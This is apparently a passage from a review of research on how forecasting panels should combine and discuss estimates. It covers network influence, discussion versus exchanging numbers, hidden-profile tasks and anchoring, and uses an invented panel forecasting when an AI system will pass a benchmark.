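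In the 13 decentralised networks, the standard deviation of the estimates fell by 43% between the first and third rounds, broadly in line with the Zurich results. Individual error fell by 23%. The median's error fell by 12%, from 0.76 to 0.67 standard deviations, and the mean improved too, so this time the group's estimate improved along with its members' own. The centralised networks were as likely to get worse as to get better, and the result depended on whether the central person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth.

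Becker and his colleagues argue that the Zurich experiment missed a real benefit because it had too few groups. They fitted a version of the DeGroot model to data from earlier experiments and found that a study of that size would have had little chance of detecting the expected improvement. Their explanation is reasonable, but it depends on their model being roughly right.

Part of the improvement in the median comes from members converging on the mean. When people estimate a count, such as sweets in a jar, the typical guess is too low and a few very high guesses raise the mean, so convergence moves the median up towards the truth. In the example with test X, the median starts close to the truth and the mean is too late, so convergence makes the median worse. An organiser can't assume that the 12% gain will carry over to a question where the typical estimate is not too low.

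A conventional Delphi resembles the decentralised network because every member receives the same summary. A meeting where everyone hears the director's estimate and few people hear anyone else's is closer to the centralised network. The experiments with pairs could not distinguish these arrangements, because each person's only contact was the other member of the pair.

### Why it helps if accurate members are stubborn

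The DeGroot model with equal influence can explain why individuals improve, but it leaves the mean unchanged. Becker argues that the mean improved in the decentralised networks because the more accurate people revised less. They had no more contacts than anyone else, but their estimates gained weight in the group's average because they stayed closer to their first estimates while others moved.

The dates for test X show how this works. Suppose the specialists who gave 2027, 2028 and 2030 are fairly sure of their reasoning and keep their estimates. The other two members are less sure and move halfway to the mean of 2034, so 2036 becomes 2035 and 2049 becomes 2041.5. The new mean is 2032.3, which cuts the error from 5 years to 3.3. Now suppose the members see the same information, but the three specialists, whose estimates were more accurate, move halfway to the mean and the other two keep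 theirs. The mean rises to 2035.7, and the error grows to 6.7 years.

The share of the gap that each member closes matters here, rather than the number of years they move. When everyone went halfway in the first example, the 2049 specialist moved 7.5 years and the 2030 specialist only two, but the mean did not change. A finding that inaccurate people make larger revisions is therefore not enough by itself, since people far from the group have further to move. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) describes a "revision coefficient" that allows for this by relating people's initial errors to the size of their revisions after accounting for the effect of social influence. The coefficient is typically positive, meaning that people who start with larger errors adjust more.

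Other evidence also links accuracy to smaller revisions. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) proposed using people's resistance to influence to improve a group's estimate. According to Becker, they reanalysed the Zurich data and found that students with more accurate estimates also revised less. Jayles and colleagues found that the typical person closed about a third of the distance to the figure they saw (the median weight was 0.34, measured on a logarithmic scale). People gave the group's estimate more weight the further it was from their own, up to a difference of more than two orders of magnitude.

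That last habit helps when the people far from the group are usually the ones who are wrong, but it does harm when an outlier knows something the others don't. If the specialist who estimated 2049 had been right, the panel would have lost its best estimate through her willingness to move towards the others. Likewise, stubbornness improves the mean only if the more stubborn members are also more accurate, and a senior specialist may have other reasons for refusing to move.

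An organiser could try to use this directly by encouraging some members to hold firm and others to adapt. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes adjusting each member's readiness to revise, on the grounds that this is more feasible than changing who influences whom. However, the method assumes the members' biases are known, and a panel forecasting a new event rarely knows them. A more modest approach is to tell members that they may leave their estimates unchanged, so that those with good reasons don't feel obliged to compromise.

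Most of the gain from seeing other members' estimates also seems to come with the first revision. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes online games in which players in groups of six judged proportions. The median individual error was 11.9 on a 100-point scale before players saw one another's answers, 10.0 after one revision and 9.8 after a second.

### Numbers alone against open discussion

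None of these experiments allowed members to talk. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát compared talking with exchanging numbers. They recruited 4,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to groups of 20, with 100 groups for each format. Each group answered one of ten questions, such as the auction price of a Van Gogh drawing or the number of shootings and similar incidents in Chicago in 2018.

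Everyone first had a minute to write a private estimate. Half the groups then talked in a chatroom for three minutes before each member gave a final estimate. In the other half, members saw a list of everyone's estimates and the average of the others' figures, revised their own, and repeated this until they had given five estimates. Both formats took four and a half minutes. The chat groups were not shown a list of first estimates, so members learned only what others chose to type.

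The researchers chose questions on which φ, the share of members whose first estimates were on the same side of the mean as the truth, would vary. In earlier experiments, most members had been on the correct side in 63% of trials and on the wrong side in only 29%, which may have made discussion look more helpful than it was. In the new experiment, the figures were 49.5% and 46.5%, and members were evenly split in the remaining trials.

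Overall, the group's mean moved closer to the truth in 54% of the discussions and 45% of the numeric exchanges. Neither figure was significantly different from 50%. The results for discussion look very different when the trials are grouped by φ. The table also includes the researchers' reanalysis of four earlier experiments, including the Zurich experiment. One of the four used discussion and three used numeric exchange.

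| Trials in which the mean improved | φ above one half | φ below one half |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, new experiment | 69% | 40% |
| Discussion, earlier data | 66% | 36% |
| Numeric exchange, new experiment | 49% | 44% |
| Numeric exchange, earlier data | 63% | 58% |

Discussion usually helped when most members started on the same side of the mean as the true answer, and usually hurt when most started on the other side. The effect of numeric exchange depended much less on where most members started. The researchers attribute this difference to how members gain influence. One persuasive or talkative person can sway everybody in a chat, while in a numeric exchange the main way to gain influence is to refuse to change one's estimate.

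In this study, discussion was significantly more likely to improve a group's mean estimate when the most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of the mean as the true answer. This pattern appeared even among anonymous strangers who had three minutes to talk and only a small payment at stake. Talkative members were not noticeably more accurate than quiet ones, so whether a group had a helpful talker was largely luck.

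Part of the explanation is less secure. If φ matters because influence is unequal, it should matter more in groups where a few people send most of the messages. The estimated effect was in that direction but was not statistically significant. In the earlier data, it had been significant under the original analysis, which left out members who never wrote a message, but it was no longer significant once the researchers corrected this. They say they had too few groups to test the mechanism properly.

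The contrast between the formats also depends partly on splitting the data at φ = 1/2. When the researchers treated φ as continuous, a higher value predicted improvement in numeric exchange too, and in the earlier data the estimated effect was slightly larger for numeric exchange than for discussion. In the new experiment's direct comparisons, discussion's lead when φ was above 1/2 fell just short of significance (P = 0.06), and numeric exchange's small lead when φ was below 1/2 could easily be chance (P = 0.82). The safest reading is that whether discussion helps or harms depends on where the group starts. The evidence that exchanging numbers alone is steadier is weaker.

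Numeric exchange did not help here, although it had improved 61% of trials in the earlier data. As the theory predicts, the researchers found that groups improved when the people with large errors were less stubborn than the others, and got worse when they were more stubborn. They suggest that confidence may not have gone with accuracy on some of their questions. For example, someone who knows a little about art could be sure of the price of a drawing and badly wrong. The researchers also accept that numeric exchange may have no general benefit. The experiment had no groups whose members revised their estimates alone, so we can't tell how much of any change came from having a second look at the question.

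Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát recommend making sure that everyone participates equally, or splitting a large panel into small groups with overlapping membership so that no one person can dominate. Both suggestions follow from the theory, but this experiment did not test them. Asking the quiet members to speak would at least take a facilitator little effort. The experiment also did not test whether members should begin with their numbers or their reasons.

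### When unequal influence helps

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that whether equal influence is best depends on the shape of the first estimates. If these have a heavy tail, a few people's extreme estimates can badly distort the mean. Giving extra weight to one randomly chosen person then usually helps, because that person is unlikely to be one of the extreme few.

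They tested this on data from four published experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks. For each task, they checked whether a heavy-tailed curve or a normal bell curve fitted the first estimates better. Groups with more concentrated influence had smaller errors on tasks where the heavy-tailed curve fitted better, while groups with more equal influence had smaller errors on the other tasks. Unlike φ, this comparison of curves doesn't require the true answer, so an organiser could make it once the first estimates are in.

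But the comparison here is with the plain mean, which performs worst when estimates have a heavy tail. The median also handles heavy tails, and it doesn't require anyone to dominate the discussion. For the five dates, giving extra weight to the 2028 specialist reduces the error from 5 years to 3.5, while taking the median reduces it to 1. The result is a good reason to check how the first estimates are distributed before combining them, but not to let one person dominate the discussion.

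### Yes-or-no questions

Exchanging estimates is riskier when members have to choose between two answers, because they can't compromise on a value in between as they can with a date. People who already agree with the majority have little reason to switch, while some of the minority give in, so the majority tends to grow whether it is right or wrong. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith call this the crowd classification problem and report it in both new data and a reanalysis of three earlier datasets.

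In this model, the majority has the advantage unless the minority's members are influential enough to offset their smaller number. If the vote is three to two, each member of the minority needs, on average, at least 1.5 times as much influence as each member of the majority. If it is four to one, the dissenter needs four times as much. A minority that is right can still win if it is persuasive, but showing the votes puts it at a disadvantage.

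Asking members for numbers first does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the panel has to vote on whether a system will pass test X by the end of 2029, and each specialist votes according to their own date. At first the specialists who estimated 2027 and 2028 vote yes, correctly, and the other three vote no. Once they see one another's dates, the specialist at 2028 moves to 2030, the one at 2049 moves to 2040, and the rest stay where they are. The mean improves from 2034 to 2032.6, but the majority for the wrong answer grows from 3–2 to 4–1. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith found that votes can get worse in this way while the average estimate gets better.

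Members can compromise on a probability, unlike a yes-or-no vote, and the identity applies to probabilities. Still, a similar pull may have affected Seaver's groups, whose probabilities moved towards 0 or 1 after interaction. For groups that must decide by voting, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith recommend keeping the votes independent. A panel that doesn't have to vote can ask for dates or probabilities and average them, which also preserves the difference between a member who narrowly favours "no" and one who thinks the milestone is twenty years away.

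## Should the discussion start from the numbers or from the reasons?

Once every member has written down an estimate, the organiser has to decide what the group should discuss first. Members can start by reading out their numbers and looking for a figure they can all accept, or they can put the numbers aside and start with reasons, asking what would have to happen before a system passes test X. IDEA, the nominal group technique and Delphi all start with the numbers. Only one experiment on numerical questions seems to have compared the two approaches directly, and starting with reasons did slightly better.

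### Combining the estimates or working out a new one

The preprint *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice with the height of the Eiffel Tower. Four people write down estimates of 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres. They could drop the two extremes and average the other two, which gives 350. They could also ignore their estimates and reason that the tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building, at 3.5 metres per storey, which also gives 350. In the second approach, called a Fermi estimate, people break the problem into simpler parts, guess a value for each part and calculate the answer from the guesses.

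In their Study 2, 240 people in Argentina first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone. They then formed 60 groups of four and discussed four of the questions in a chatroom, with up to five minutes to agree on each answer. In a short video, the researchers told half of the groups to share their initial estimates and combine them in any way they liked, and the other half to split the problem into smaller estimates and calculate.

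The groups that split the problem up had smaller errors than the groups that combined estimates, but the difference was small, at 0.26 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 0.26, p = 0.04). If errors followed a bell curve, an answer from a group that split the problem up would be more accurate than one from a group that combined estimates about 57% of the time. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the group's answer was more accurate than 73% of its members' initial estimates after splitting the problem up, compared with 63% after combining estimates (p = 0.02).

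The result is less secure than the p-value of 0.04 suggests. With such a small effect, 60 groups alone could hardly produce that p-value, so the test seems to count every discussed question as a separate case. But answers from the same four people are probably not independent.

All 240 people wrote down estimates before the discussion, so the experiment tests only whether to open the discussion with those estimates, not whether to form them. The two sets of groups also differed in another way, because one learned a method for solving the problem while the other was told only to pool what it had. No groups shared their numbers and then split the problem up, and none simply explained their reasoning in the ordinary way. A panel that looks at its estimates briefly before working through the parts might do just as well.

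In Study 1, groups received no such instructions. Ten trained raters read the chats of 125 groups and scored each chat from 0 to 10 for combining numbers and, separately, for decomposition. Groups seldom did both (the two scores had a correlation of −0.92). Chats with more decomposition tended to end in smaller errors, but the correlation was only −0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Groups that relied more on decomposition had not started with better estimates, and longer chats were not significantly more accurate.

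Two of the chats concern the number of steps inside the Obelisk in Buenos Aires, which has 206. In one, the members had written 75, 100, 300 and 400, and after brief bargaining they settled on 250. In the other, one member guessed that the Obelisk was 70 metres tall, and another compared it to a building with 20 floors. Ten steps per floor would make 200, but another member thought 15 was more realistic, which would make 300. They also settled on 250. The two answers are equally accurate, but only the second group stated assumptions that a newcomer could check. Anyone who knows how many steps a normal floor has could improve the second answer without knowing anything about the Obelisk.

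In Study 3, all 160 participants learned the Fermi method, then half used it in groups of four and half used it alone. People who had worked in groups gave more accurate private estimates afterwards. Their chats also contained more corrections, such as "too much", and these corrections were associated with smaller errors. But the comparison uses individual errors, which usually fall when people move towards one another for any reason. Some of the groups' advantage might therefore have appeared even if members had only exchanged numbers.

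### What one panel gains and what several gain

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes a much larger experiment that the same laboratory had run earlier, at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. The 5,180 participants first answered eight questions alone, writing down each answer within 20 seconds. They then sat in groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone. The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete answer sheets.

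The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial estimates from those 280 groups. Having a second try explains little of this, since the average of people's revised answers improved by less than 3% on questions that nobody discussed. Navajas and colleagues also calculated what the groups would have answered by following each of seven simple rules, such as taking the median or adopting the most confident member's figure. The groups' actual agreed answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the seven rules.

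The groups therefore seem to have done more than combine their numbers. In a follow-up with 20 groups of students, members rated how much various procedures had contributed to the agreed answers. They gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" an average of 7.7 out of 10, and averaging the estimates between 3.5 and 5, depending on the question. People may flatter themselves when they describe how they reached a decision, and Study 1 in the later preprint was partly meant to check for this by reading what groups wrote.

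An organiser with only one small panel may not gain accuracy from discussion, because in the same experiment one group's agreed answer was not detectably better than the average of five initial estimates. The advantage appeared when Navajas and colleagues averaged the agreed answers of several groups. Those answers were less biased than the averages of the initial estimates, but discussion also pushed different groups' answers further apart.

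These two effects can cancel out for one panel but not for several, as an invented example shows. Suppose the average of a panel's initial estimates is typically four years too early, with a standard deviation of two years between panels. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, 16 + 4 = 20. If discussion halves the bias to two years but doubles the standard deviation to four, the expected squared error is still 4 + 16 = 20, so discussion does not help a single panel. If the organiser averages four separate panels, the variance falls to a quarter and the bias stays the same. The expected squared error is then 16 + 1 = 17 without discussion and 4 + 4 = 8 with it.

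This gives some experimental support for splitting a large panel into small groups, which Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát had recommended without testing. The groups have to stay separate for the split to help. When Navajas and colleagues averaged revised estimates from people in different groups, the error was on average 26% lower than when they averaged estimates from the same number of people in fewer groups.

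### A chat with the numbers already on the screen

In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) showed groups the numbers and let them exchange reasons at the same time. Students at the University of Pennsylvania first answered 16 questions alone. Some then discussed each question for 90 seconds in an online chat with a group of eight to ten people, on a page that showed everyone's initial estimate and confidence, before giving a second private estimate. Others answered again on their own.

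Students who chatted improved on 12 of the 16 questions, while those who answered twice alone did not improve significantly on any. One question asked for the height of the world's tallest building, then 2,723 feet. Among students who chatted, the median error fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148 when bonuses depended on their own accuracy, and from 2,093 to 948 when bonuses depended on the group's median. Among students working alone, it fell from 1,770 to 1,673.

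Showing everyone's estimates at the start evidently does not ruin a discussion. But every group that chatted saw the estimates, so we can't tell whether the students would have improved more if they had exchanged reasons first.

The chats complicate the case for starting from reasons. Three raters sorted the messages into categories, and Gürçay and colleagues checked which categories predicted the error of the group's median. Groups that stated or repeated more estimates had smaller errors, as did groups whose members changed their estimates more often. Groups that questioned claims or looked for an expert had larger errors, perhaps because their members knew they lacked relevant knowledge. Supplying information that others might not know did not significantly predict the error.

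This seems to contradict Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, who found that sharing numbers was associated with larger errors. Gürçay and colleagues' evidence is weak, though. They ran the analysis after seeing their main results, all the categories together explained about 3% of the variation, and the raters agreed no better than chance on when somebody had changed an estimate. The initial estimates were also already on the screen, so a typed number may have been a new figure that a member proposed after some thought. In the Argentine chats, a typed number was more often one that somebody had brought to the discussion.

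### Confidence as a guide to whom to believe

When members state their numbers without reasons, the others have little to judge them by except how sure each person sounds. In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) used 969 discussions by 211 teams to examine when confidence is a good enough guide. Silver and Mellers explained in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that each participant typed in an estimate, for example of the diameter of Neptune, and rated their confidence in it. Participants then talked for two or three minutes and typed in a second estimate, without having to agree with one another.

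For each team, the researchers calculated whether the members with more accurate initial estimates were also more confident. If they were, the team's average was more likely to improve after discussion, but improvement was less likely if the least accurate members were the most confident. The researchers were less interested in the team's overall confidence than in which members were more confident.

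As with φ, an organiser can't calculate this for a new question without knowing the answer. Silver suggests that organisers instead test potential team members on questions with known answers and ask how sure they are of each answer. This would identify people who judge their own knowledge well on those questions, but someone who knows their limits in geography may not know them in machine learning.

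Members also can't tell whether a discussion has worked. Their confidence rose in about 90% of cases, but the average estimate improved in only 55% to 60%. An organiser who asks them whether the discussion was useful will therefore nearly always hear yes, even when the estimate didn't improve.

Reasons give members something to judge besides confidence. A specialist who is certain that no system will pass before 2045 can be very persuasive until she explains that she is relying on a benchmark result from three years ago. In the interview, Mellers advises people to think of a reason they might be wrong, hear both everyone's estimate and the reasons behind it, and change their own estimate only if they trust those reasons. She and Silver were still designing studies to test this advice at the time.

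### The hidden-profile objection

The experiments so far suggest that talking helps because people reason together. Research on group choices suggests that hearing the others' conclusions first may make people listen less carefully to their reasons. Most of this research uses a task called a hidden profile, in which the facts each member holds point to the wrong option and only the group's combined facts point to the right one.

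*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and candidate B has the reverse. The facts are distributed as follows.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that all three judges know | 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths |
| Further facts that only one judge knows | 2 strengths for each judge | 2 weaknesses for each judge |
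| What each judge sees | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses |
| What the group knows | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

All three judges arrive preferring B. If they begin by saying so, they discover that they agree and have little reason to keep discussing. Groups generally do badly on such tasks. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a review of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information.

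Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested whether hearing preferences first adds to the problem. They began with a simulated discussion, which Jarrett (2010) describes in *Don’t start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*. Participants read some of the facts about several job candidates, then received the facts that the other group members had. Before this second step, the researchers also showed some participants invented preferences attributed to the other members. These participants were less likely to choose the best candidate.

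Participants who knew the others' preferences paid less attention to the new facts, which seems to explain their worse decisions. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt ruled out two other explanations, that people were defending their own choice and that they had too much to read. Decisions were worse even when one of the other members favoured the right candidate. In the last experiment, 180 students met face to face in groups of three, and again the groups that began by exchanging preferences made worse decisions.

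### From job candidates to dates

A forecasting panel can contain a hidden profile too. Suppose that five specialists all know the same encouraging facts about test X, which on their own suggest 2028. Each specialist also knows about one obstacle that the others don't, and each obstacle would delay a pass by two years. All five therefore write 2030. If they begin by revealing their estimates, they'll see that they agree and may end the discussion early. If the delays add up, however, the right answer is 2038. Averaging can't help, because every estimate has the same error. The panel can discover that it is eight years off only by listing all five obstacles.

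Suppose the specialists write 2028, 2029, 2030, 2033 and 2045. Seeing these numbers helps them decide what to discuss, because someone will want to know why one of them wrote 2045. A preference between job candidates carries less information, since it doesn't show whether a judge prefers B slightly or strongly. Forecasters can also average their numbers, which often works well, while judges can't choose a candidate halfway between A and B. And in a hidden profile, the experimenter has arranged the facts so that the initial preferences are wrong, while in the simulated discussions the experimenters made up the "other members' preferences".

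The size of the effect on choices is therefore a poor guide to its size on forecasts. The explanation for the effect applies better to forecasts, because someone who hears five dates may stop listening to the arguments, whether or not the dates are good. But Gürçay and colleagues' students improved while they could see all the estimates, so any loss of attention can't have been large enough to cancel the benefit of discussion. Nobody seems to have measured whether panel members who give numerical estimates remember fewer of their colleagues' arguments after seeing the numbers.

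Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and other colleagues examined how group members judge new facts. People tend to rate facts more favourably when these fit what they already prefer. Making the correct answer easier to demonstrate reduced this tendency, but only among people who had not learned the others' preferences. Nobody can demonstrate the correct date of a future milestone, so a forecasting panel would lack this protection whether or not its members knew each other's preferences.

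Keeping the preferences secret would not solve the problem by itself. In *Process gains in group decision making* (2011), Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt report that groups fail at hidden profiles mainly because members share too little of what they know, and that groups sometimes fail even when the discussion doesn't have this problem. Disagreement seems to help. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four candidates, and they present differences between members' initial preferences as an aid to good decisions. A facilitator can use this without revealing any estimates. If five private estimates are nearly identical, the facilitator knows that disagreement won't push members to explain their reasoning, and can ask each of them for a reason the others may not have heard.

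### Written reasons and forecasting teams

Delphi should be well suited to comparing numbers with reasons, since the facilitator controls everything that members see. Gürçay and colleagues summarise two relevant studies. In 1974, Roger Best found that a Delphi group given statistics and written reasons was more accurate than one given only statistics. In 2005, Rowe, Wright and McColl found that either statistics or arguments improved accuracy compared with no feedback.

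These results suggest that written reasons are worth collecting, but they don't settle whether the numbers or the reasons should come first. Best's group received both together, and finding that two kinds of feedback are each better than no feedback doesn't show which of the two is better. Reasons also don't help when nobody has good ones. Boje and Murnighan's students sent one another estimates with reasons attached, and their average estimate of Jupiter's diameter still moved further from the truth.

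The Good Judgment Project was a research team in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. It randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams as they gave probabilities for geopolitical events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers and her colleagues report that teamwork improved both calibration and resolution, which is the ability to give clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, which covers three years, thousands of forecasters and hundreds of events, also reports that teams were more accurate.

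According to Gürçay and colleagues, the teams shared information and reasons, motivated their members and corrected obvious errors in one another's forecasts. Members had to see those forecasts to correct them, so these teams also mixed numbers and reasons. They worked on questions over long periods, during which members could look things up and update their forecasts. Their success is good evidence that collaboration can improve forecasts of real events, which experiments on trivia can't provide, but it doesn't show whether an organiser should hide the estimates for the first half hour.

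### Reasons first, numbers before the revision

The evidence leans towards having members write down their estimates privately and give them to the facilitator, then discuss their reasons without stating their numbers, preferably by splitting the question into parts. The facilitator would then reveal the initial estimates, the group would discuss any large gaps that remain, and everyone would revise in private. None of the standard methods follows exactly this sequence.

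For test X, the specialists might ask how far the best current system is from a pass, how quickly scores have been rising and what could change that rate. If the best score is 40%, a pass requires 85% and scores rise by 15 points a year, a system should pass in three years. One member may object that the last few points are usually the hardest, and another that the organisers are about to replace the easy questions. The group can then adjust the part of the calculation each objection concerns. But if everyone accepts 15 points a year and the true figure is 5, the whole panel will be wrong, which is one reason to keep the initial estimates and look at them afterwards.

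Revealing the numbers eventually still seems worthwhile. In the experiments on pairs, comparing estimates helped partners catch very large errors, and a group that never mentions dates will miss some errors of that kind. If a specialist still forecasts 2049 after an hour of arguments for 2030, she has either missed something or knows something the others don't, and the group can only find out which if it sees her number.

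The case for discussing reasons before revealing estimates is weak to moderate. It rests partly on one experiment, which compared a problem-solving method with pooling numbers and found a small effect. The other evidence comes from studies in which researchers designed the choices so that initial preferences would be misleading. No experiment has withheld the estimates during the discussion and then revealed them before the revision. An organiser who already runs IDEA or Delphi well has no strong reason to abandon it, but could try discussing reasons first on a random half of the questions and compare the errors once the answers are known.

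## Do first estimates anchor the panel?

First estimates anchor later ones, but the harm depends on who made the first estimate. People stay too close to their own first number, which hurts their individual accuracy more than the group's average. Seeing a colleague's number before settling on their own is riskier, because their estimate then reflects less of what they knew. A number from the organiser can pull every member in the same direction, creating a shared error that averaging can't remove.

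### A member's own number

In *Two to tango*, Minson and colleagues asked 66 Israeli business students, working in pairs, nine questions, such as how much an average family of four spends on food each month. The students then saw their partner's answers and revised their own. On average, they moved only 30% of the way towards their partner's answer, instead of halfway, and they favoured their own answer in 73% of cases. They were more likely to favour their own answer when the two were far apart, although that is when the truth is most likely to lie between them. In a second experiment, telling students the correct answer after each question did not make them any more open to their partners' answers.

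The harm to accuracy was small, however. The students' typical error fell from a factor of about 2.4 to about 2.1 after they revised, and a plain average of each pair's answers would have done no better.

The students may have stuck to their estimates because they had written them down, or simply because they already had opinions. One way to test this is to show some people the advice before they form a view. Psychologists call this kind of experiment a judge-advisor system and usually trace it to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). In *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015), Rader, Soll and Larrick used it in five studies to compare people who estimated first with people who saw the advice first.

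The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of these studies, in which people guessed the age of someone in a photograph. In one, 605 people received the median guess of a separate group as sensible advice. Those who saw the advice before the photograph had less confidence in the advice and tended to settle on an age slightly above or below it. Those who had already guessed tended to follow the advice if it was close to their guess and ignore it otherwise.

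In the other study, with 1,232 people, some of the advice was absurd, such as that a man of 40 was 20 or 60. It led people who saw it before making their own guess to answer far from the truth. People who guessed before seeing any advice were less affected by it and were more accurate overall. Both groups were more accurate than people who received no advice.

These results make sense if people adjust from the first number they see. If 40 is a good estimate, someone who sees it first drifts to, say, 37 or 44, while someone who sees 60 first comes down but stops too soon, perhaps at 50. Someone who has already guessed 41 starts from their own number instead, so they take 40 as confirmation and 60 as a mistake.

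Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, found that people can make better use of others' estimates when they have no opinion of their own. They asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. About half the students wrote an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and gave a final answer. Their average error fell from 91 calories to 76, although they left their own number unchanged more than half the time. The other students saw a code letter instead of the food's name, along with six estimates from people who had known what the food was. Their average error was 66 calories, apparently because they had no opinion to defend and weighted the six numbers more evenly. The simple average of the six numbers had an error of about 55 calories.

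A second experiment left out the written first estimate. Students who knew the food had an average error of 76.0 calories, almost the same as the 76.2 for those in the first experiment, who had written one down. A comparison across experiments is rough, but it suggests that people stick to an opinion whether or not they have recorded it. An organiser who skips the written estimates to keep members flexible may gain nothing.

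A panel can't copy the code letters either. The students who saw them did well only because other people had looked at the food and formed a view, and the members of a forecasting panel have to form that view themselves.

When panel members cling to their first estimates, the panel's average often doesn't change. If they all give their own estimates the same extra weight, the mean stays the same, as in the DeGroot model, and the organiser can weight the estimates equally afterwards. But anchoring can bias the average when the discussion turns up new evidence. Suppose the members learn that test X will soon drop its easy questions, and that this should add ten years to everyone's date. If each adds only six, because ten feels like too big a change from their written estimate, the average ends up four years too early.

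People can under-react in this way even without making an estimate of their own. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite 1968 work by Ward Edwards in which participants updated hypotheses that the experimenter had given them. Participants needed between two and five observations to change their minds as much as one observation justified.

### Does a written commitment make people stubborn?

In the classic experiment on this question, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished between two reasons for following a group. People may accept what others say as evidence (informational influence), or they may go along to meet others' expectations, whatever they believe (normative influence).

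The 101 students at New York University had to say which of three lines matched the length of a given line. The task was easy, but on 12 of every 18 trials the other participants all gave the same wrong answer. In the face-to-face version, the other participants were three actors in the room. In the anonymous version, each student sat behind partitions and watched lights that supposedly showed the others' answers. Some students wrote down their own judgement before learning the others' answers. Each student completed two series of trials, and so had 24 chances to copy a wrong answer.

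| What the student did before learning the others' answers | Wrong answers copied, face to face | Wrong answers copied, anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet and later threw it away | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Writing on an unsigned sheet cut copied errors by about three-quarters, and signing the sheet did not reduce them further. Face to face, students who signed gave in more often than those with unsigned sheets, and the difference in total errors was statistically significant (p = .01). Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with unsigned sheets had still felt publicly committed. They also tried a children's writing pad that erases when its sheet is lifted, and made it clear to students that nobody else would ever know what they had written. The pad reduced copying too, but significantly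 less than a signed sheet did.

Writing down an answer makes people less likely to give in to the group, but for the same reason it makes them less likely to correct a mistake. Sticking to an answer looked good in the experiment because the actors were wrong on every trial that counted. If the actors had been right and the student wrong, it would have preserved the student's error. There were also only about a dozen students in each cell of the table, and they could see the lines or had seen them seconds earlier, whereas nobody can check the date of a future milestone by looking.

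The results give little support to the fear that public commitment is worse than private commitment, but they don't rule it out, because "public" meant only that the experimenter would read the sheet. No student announced a first judgement to the group and then had to retract it in front of them, as a member of a nominal group may have to.

In another condition, fifteen anonymous students, who wrote nothing down, heard that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. They copied 12.47 wrong answers on average, more than twice as many as anonymous students without the prize, even though agreeing with a wrong answer could only hurt their group's chances. Seven of them mentioned a sense of obligation to the others. An organiser who appeals to team spirit when introducing a panel may therefore make its members less independent, even when everyone wants the right answer.

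### Other members' numbers and the order of speaking

When members state their estimates in turn, the first speaker has an advantage regardless of rank or eloquence. The five specialists' private dates for test X are 2028, 2029, 2030, 2033 and 2045, with a mean of 2033. Suppose that nobody has written anything down, and that each speaker after the first moves 30% of the way from their private date to the average of the dates already spoken. The students in Minson and colleagues' study moved about that far.

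If the specialist at 2045 speaks first and the others follow from latest to earliest, the average of the spoken dates is 2035.4. If they speak in the opposite order, it is 2031.7. The same five people with the same opinions have produced forecasts almost four years apart. The first speaker's private date makes up 35% of the final average and the last speaker's only 14%, though all five are equally open to persuasion. (The figures are invented, but any steady pull towards earlier speakers has this effect.)

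The best field evidence on estimates given in sequence comes from Estimize, a website where people forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. Before entering a forecast, users could open a page showing everyone's forecasts and the current average. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) tracked whether users had viewed this page before making each of 38,115 forecasts. The users included financial analysts, other professionals and students, and about 16 of them typically made forecasts for each earnings announcement.

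Users who had looked at the page made slightly more accurate forecasts individually, but the average of their forecasts was less accurate. Da and Huang split the forecasts for each announcement by whether the user had looked, and the average of the forecasts made without looking was more accurate in 59% of cases. The squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Looking reduced the individual errors, but it reduced the variance by more. Errors in the early forecasts were also more likely to persist to the end when more of the late forecasts came from people who had looked.

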